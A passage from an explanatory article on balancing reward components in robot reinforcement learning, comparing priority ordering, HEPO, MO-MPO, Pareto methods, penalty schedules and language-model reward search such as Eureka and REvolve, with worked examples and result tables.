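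Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients for the first and second priorities are (1, 0) and (−3, 1). Following their sum, (−2, 1), would harm the first priority. The method removes the part of the second gradient that conflicts with the first and moves along what remains, (0, 1). A small enough step in that direction improves the second priority and leaves the first unchanged. Multiplying the second component by 1,000 would give (0, 1,000), which is the same direction. The designer therefore doesn't have to match the components' scales, though a larger gradient could still lead to a larger step.

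In this example, the first priority stops improving. To prevent that, each update includes a random number of priorities, counting from the top. With three components, about a third of updates include only the first, a third include the first two, and a third include all three.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method in a simple navigation task where the agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and then reach a goal. Over ten runs, the agent avoided the obstacle and earned an average goal reward of 427. Agents using two earlier priority methods earned 714 and 740 but went through the obstacle.

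They also trained the Humanoid for 7 million steps, with five runs per method. The comparison is with PPO using Gymnasium's default weights.

| Measure | PPO | Priority order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival bonus | 571 ± 53 | 543 ± 30 |
| Forward speed | 62 ± 22 | 108 ± 32 |
| Control cost | 27 ± 3 | 16 ± 1 |
| Total | 620 ± 68 | 624 ± 54 |

(The components add up to 606 and 635, so they don't quite match the printed totals.)

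Qiu and colleagues conclude that the priority order led to a more robust and balanced policy, but the separate components suggest a less favorable reading. At 5 per step, a survival bonus of 543 means the robot trained with the priority order fell after about 109 steps, or 1.6 seconds. PPO's robot lasted 1.7 seconds, and one that never fell would have earned 5,000. The priority order did produce more forward movement with less effort, but neither method came close to achieving the first priority. The difference of 4 in the totals is far too small to be meaningful.

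Qiu and colleagues attribute the slightly lower survival bonus to the random choice of priorities, which leaves only some of the training focused on staying upright. The rule also protects the first priority only against small losses at each step, and it doesn't require the robot to master balance before it tries to go faster.

### Keeping helper rewards subordinate

The designer often knows what counts as success but adds other rewards to make learning easier. A robot that must open a cabinet might get a task reward of 1 for opening it and helper rewards for moving its hand towards the handle. The designer wants the helper rewards to affect behaviour only when they help with the task.

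Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, turn this into a limit. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies together. One learns only from the helper rewards. The other learns from both kinds and must do at least as well as the first on the task reward. At each step, the second policy receives

(1 + α) × task reward + helper reward

where α rises while that policy does worse on the task than the helper-only policy, and falls when it does better. If α reaches 1, for example, the task reward counts double. Each policy collects half of the training data and both learn from all of it, so the method needs no more data than ordinary PPO.

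On 29 simulated robot tasks with professionally designed helper rewards, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on those rewards alone. Its advantage was greater when the rewards were worse. Twelve graduate students with varying experience each wrote helper rewards for the cabinet task. Two of them reversed a sign, so the robot earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 1 is PPO's result with the original expert reward, HEPO scored 0.94 with these rewards and PPO scored 0.44. HEPO did clearly better with nine of the twelve students' rewards.

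Lee and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. It did no better than the task reward alone on the 29 tasks and scored 0 with the students' rewards. But they used the helper reward as the potential, and it may be a poor guide to a state's value. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) instead estimates the potential from recorded behaviour, using an upper bound on the return achievable from each state. It reports better results than unshaped SAC on several control tasks in which the agent lacked some of the information available when the data was recorded.

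HEPO's guarantee is only as strong as the helper-only policy. If that policy never opens the cabinet, any other policy does at least as well, so nothing raises α. The task and helper rewards are then added at the scales they were written with, and a large helper reward could still dominate. Lee and colleagues also list the memory needed for a second policy as an obstacle to using the method with large language models.

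The designer also has to trust the task reward. For the walking robots, that reward measured only progress or speed, so a policy could satisfy HEPO's condition with an ugly or damaging gait.

### Limiting each component's pull on the policy

Another approach is to limit how far each component can change the policy. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) introduced MO-MPO, which lets designers express preferences without putting the components on the same scale. For each component, MO-MPO works out how the policy would change if only that component mattered, and keeps the change within a limit ε that the designer sets. It then trains the policy to match all of these changes as closely as possible.

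Suppose a policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability. Component 1 favours A and has an ε of 0.02, while component 2 favours B and has an ε of 0.08. MO-MPO measures the change in the policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With these values of ε, component 1 can raise the probability of A to about 60%, and component 2 can lower it to about 30%. Fitting one policy to both proposals gives A a probability of about 45%.

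Multiplying component 1 by 1,000 does not change the result, because its ε still stops it at 60%. A change of units therefore has no effect here, though it would change the balance of a weighted sum. The drawback resembles the one we saw with separately normalised language-model rewards. A component that hardly differs between actions can still use its full ε, even when the small difference is just an error in the critic's predictions.

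A designer choosing ε also still has to decide how important each objective is relative to the others, but in less familiar units. Few designers could predict what gait an ε of 0.02 for energy would produce. The paper obtained a range of trade-offs by training with many values of ε, which it acknowledges took a lot of computation.

### Training many policies and choosing later

A designer can train policies for many weightings and compare them before choosing a trade-off. Xu and colleagues did this for simulated robots in 2020 with PGMORL, which trains a population of policies and predicts which weightings will improve them most. In 2025, Liu and colleagues applied Pareto set learning, which also aims to cover the trade-offs more efficiently.

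Efficiency matters because the number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of components. If the weights add up to 1 and each is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two components, 66 for three and over 8 million for the Unitree G1's 18. A designer would have to combine those 18 into a few groups and fix the weights within each group by hand.

Teoh and colleagues included PGMORL among the eight multi-objective algorithms in their benchmark, which varied conditions such as friction and body mass. They scored each algorithm by comparing the range of trade-offs it found with the best range known. For two components scaled from 0 to 1, the score is a ratio of areas. If the best known compromise is (0.6, 0.6) and the algorithm finds (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.25 / 0.36, or 0.69.

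The best algorithm in each case scored 0.66 on Lunar Lander, 0.56 on Hopper, 0.41 on the Humanoid and 0.28 on HalfCheetah. These scores measure performance across many environments at once, so they may understate what the algorithms can do in a single one. Still, a designer who chose from the Humanoid set would miss many of the better options.

One result supports choosing the weights after training, even when the designer has a single reward in mind. Teoh and colleagues scored every Hopper policy on the standard weighted reward, and several multi-objective algorithms beat SAC, even though SAC had trained on that reward. The best weighting depended on the conditions. On normal ground, the robot leaned forward to gain speed, but on slippery ground it did better when the weighting put more emphasis on keeping its torso high.

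The comparison favoured the multi-objective methods in two ways. Their training included torso height, which the standard reward leaves out, and the researchers chose the best policy separately for each environment. SAC had as many attempts as the multi-objective methods had policies, but a robot in the field would have to recognise that the ground was slippery before it could switch policies.

### Phasing in penalties

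Some designers still pick weights by hand but adjust when they take effect. Zhu and colleagues, for example, raised several penalties from zero over the first 10,000 training steps.

The schedule takes almost no work to add, but there is little evidence of how much it helps. Zhu and colleagues tested their system without motor calibration and without the gait reward, but not without the schedule. The best measured support in the work discussed so far comes from MacGlashan and colleagues' Bipedal Walker experiment, where raising the penalty for falling over the course of training led to faster early progress.

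A fixed schedule also doesn't adjust to what the robot has learned. If the robot still can't walk after 10,000 steps, the penalties reach full strength anyway, and it may learn to stand still. A Lagrangian weight does respond to the robot's measured violations, but it rises fastest when they are large, which is often at the start, when the robot most needs freedom to experiment.

### Letting a language model search for the reward

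A program can also search for the components and their weights. Eureka did this by having GPT-4 revise the best reward from each round. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object in *REvolve* that Eureka needs a separate measure of success to decide which reward is best. They argue that a designer who could write a good measure could write a good reward about as easily.

A measure of success can be simpler than a reward because it only has to rank finished policies, not guide an untrained policy as it learns. For example, whether the cabinet opened is a good measure of success but a poor reward for an untrained robot arm. For tasks such as driving well or walking naturally, however, the measure is just as hard to write as the reward.

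REvolve uses human judgments instead. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards, and a policy trains on each one. People then watch pairs of 30- to 40-second videos, choose the better behaviour and mark what they liked or disliked. The program converts their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. For the next round, GPT-4 either changes one component of a successful reward or combines components from two successful rewards. After seven rounds, the search has trained policies on 112 rewards.

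A new group of people then compared the best Humanoid policies from each method.

| Source of the reward | Elo score |
| --- | --- |
| REvolve with human feedback | 1586 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1557 |
| REvolve with automatic feedback | 1514 |
| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1434 |
| Gymnasium's default reward | 1407 |

By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer REvolve's policy to the one trained on Gymnasium's reward about 74% of the time, but to the policy from Eureka with human feedback only about 54% of the time. Human feedback made a larger difference to Eureka, whose version with feedback would be preferred to its automatic version 67% of the time. The automatic versions received statistics on the reward components, as in the original Eureka, and used a written measure to choose between rewards, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better comments and how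 much from better selection.

The search takes a lot of computing and human effort. For the Humanoid, each round took about 24 hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, or nearly 2,700 processor-hours for seven rounds. In every round, ten people each judged 20 pairs of videos. Hazra and colleagues therefore ran only two searches per task, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

Their driving experiment shows why someone has to check the measure as well as the policy. They trained new policies on REvolve's best driving reward in heavier traffic, and these scored 0.68 on the written measure, not far below a human driver's 0.75. But the human driver completed all 1,000 steps of each episode, while the trained car lasted an average of 135. A search that maximised this measure could therefore look nearly finished when the car still couldn't complete the drive.

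Human judges can also miss problems that a short video doesn't show, such as a motor close to overheating or a fall that happens once an hour. The more recent system used GPT-5 instead of human judges to watch its robots during the search, and another language model did the final scoring. This reduces the human work the search requires, but if both models miss the same fault, nobody will notice it until a person checks the robot.

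### Choosing between the methods

Limits are probably the easiest place to start for a reward like the Unitree G1's. Several of its 18 components, such as falling and sliding feet, describe events whose rate the designer could limit. Training many policies makes more sense when there are only two or three components and people disagree about their importance.

| Method | What the designer specifies | What can stay hidden | What it costs to train |
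| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits with adjustable weights | A limit for each cost | The exchange rate, unless the program logs the weights | One policy, but training can be unstable |
| Limits with a barrier | A limit for each cost | How much reward each limit gives up | Little more than ordinary training |
| Priority order | A ranking | How much the lower priorities lose | A gradient for each component at every update |
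| HEPO | A task reward and helper rewards | The balance among the helper rewards | A second policy, but no extra data |
| MO-MPO | A maximum policy change for each component | The exchange rate those maximums produce | Many runs to compare trade-offs |
| Many policies | The components, then a choice | Trade-offs the search never found | Many policies, or one that covers many weightings |
| Penalty schedule | Final weights and a timetable | Whether the robot is ready for the penalties | Almost nothing extra |
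| Automated search | A measure of success or human judges | Faults that the measure or the judges miss | 112 training runs per search in REvolve |
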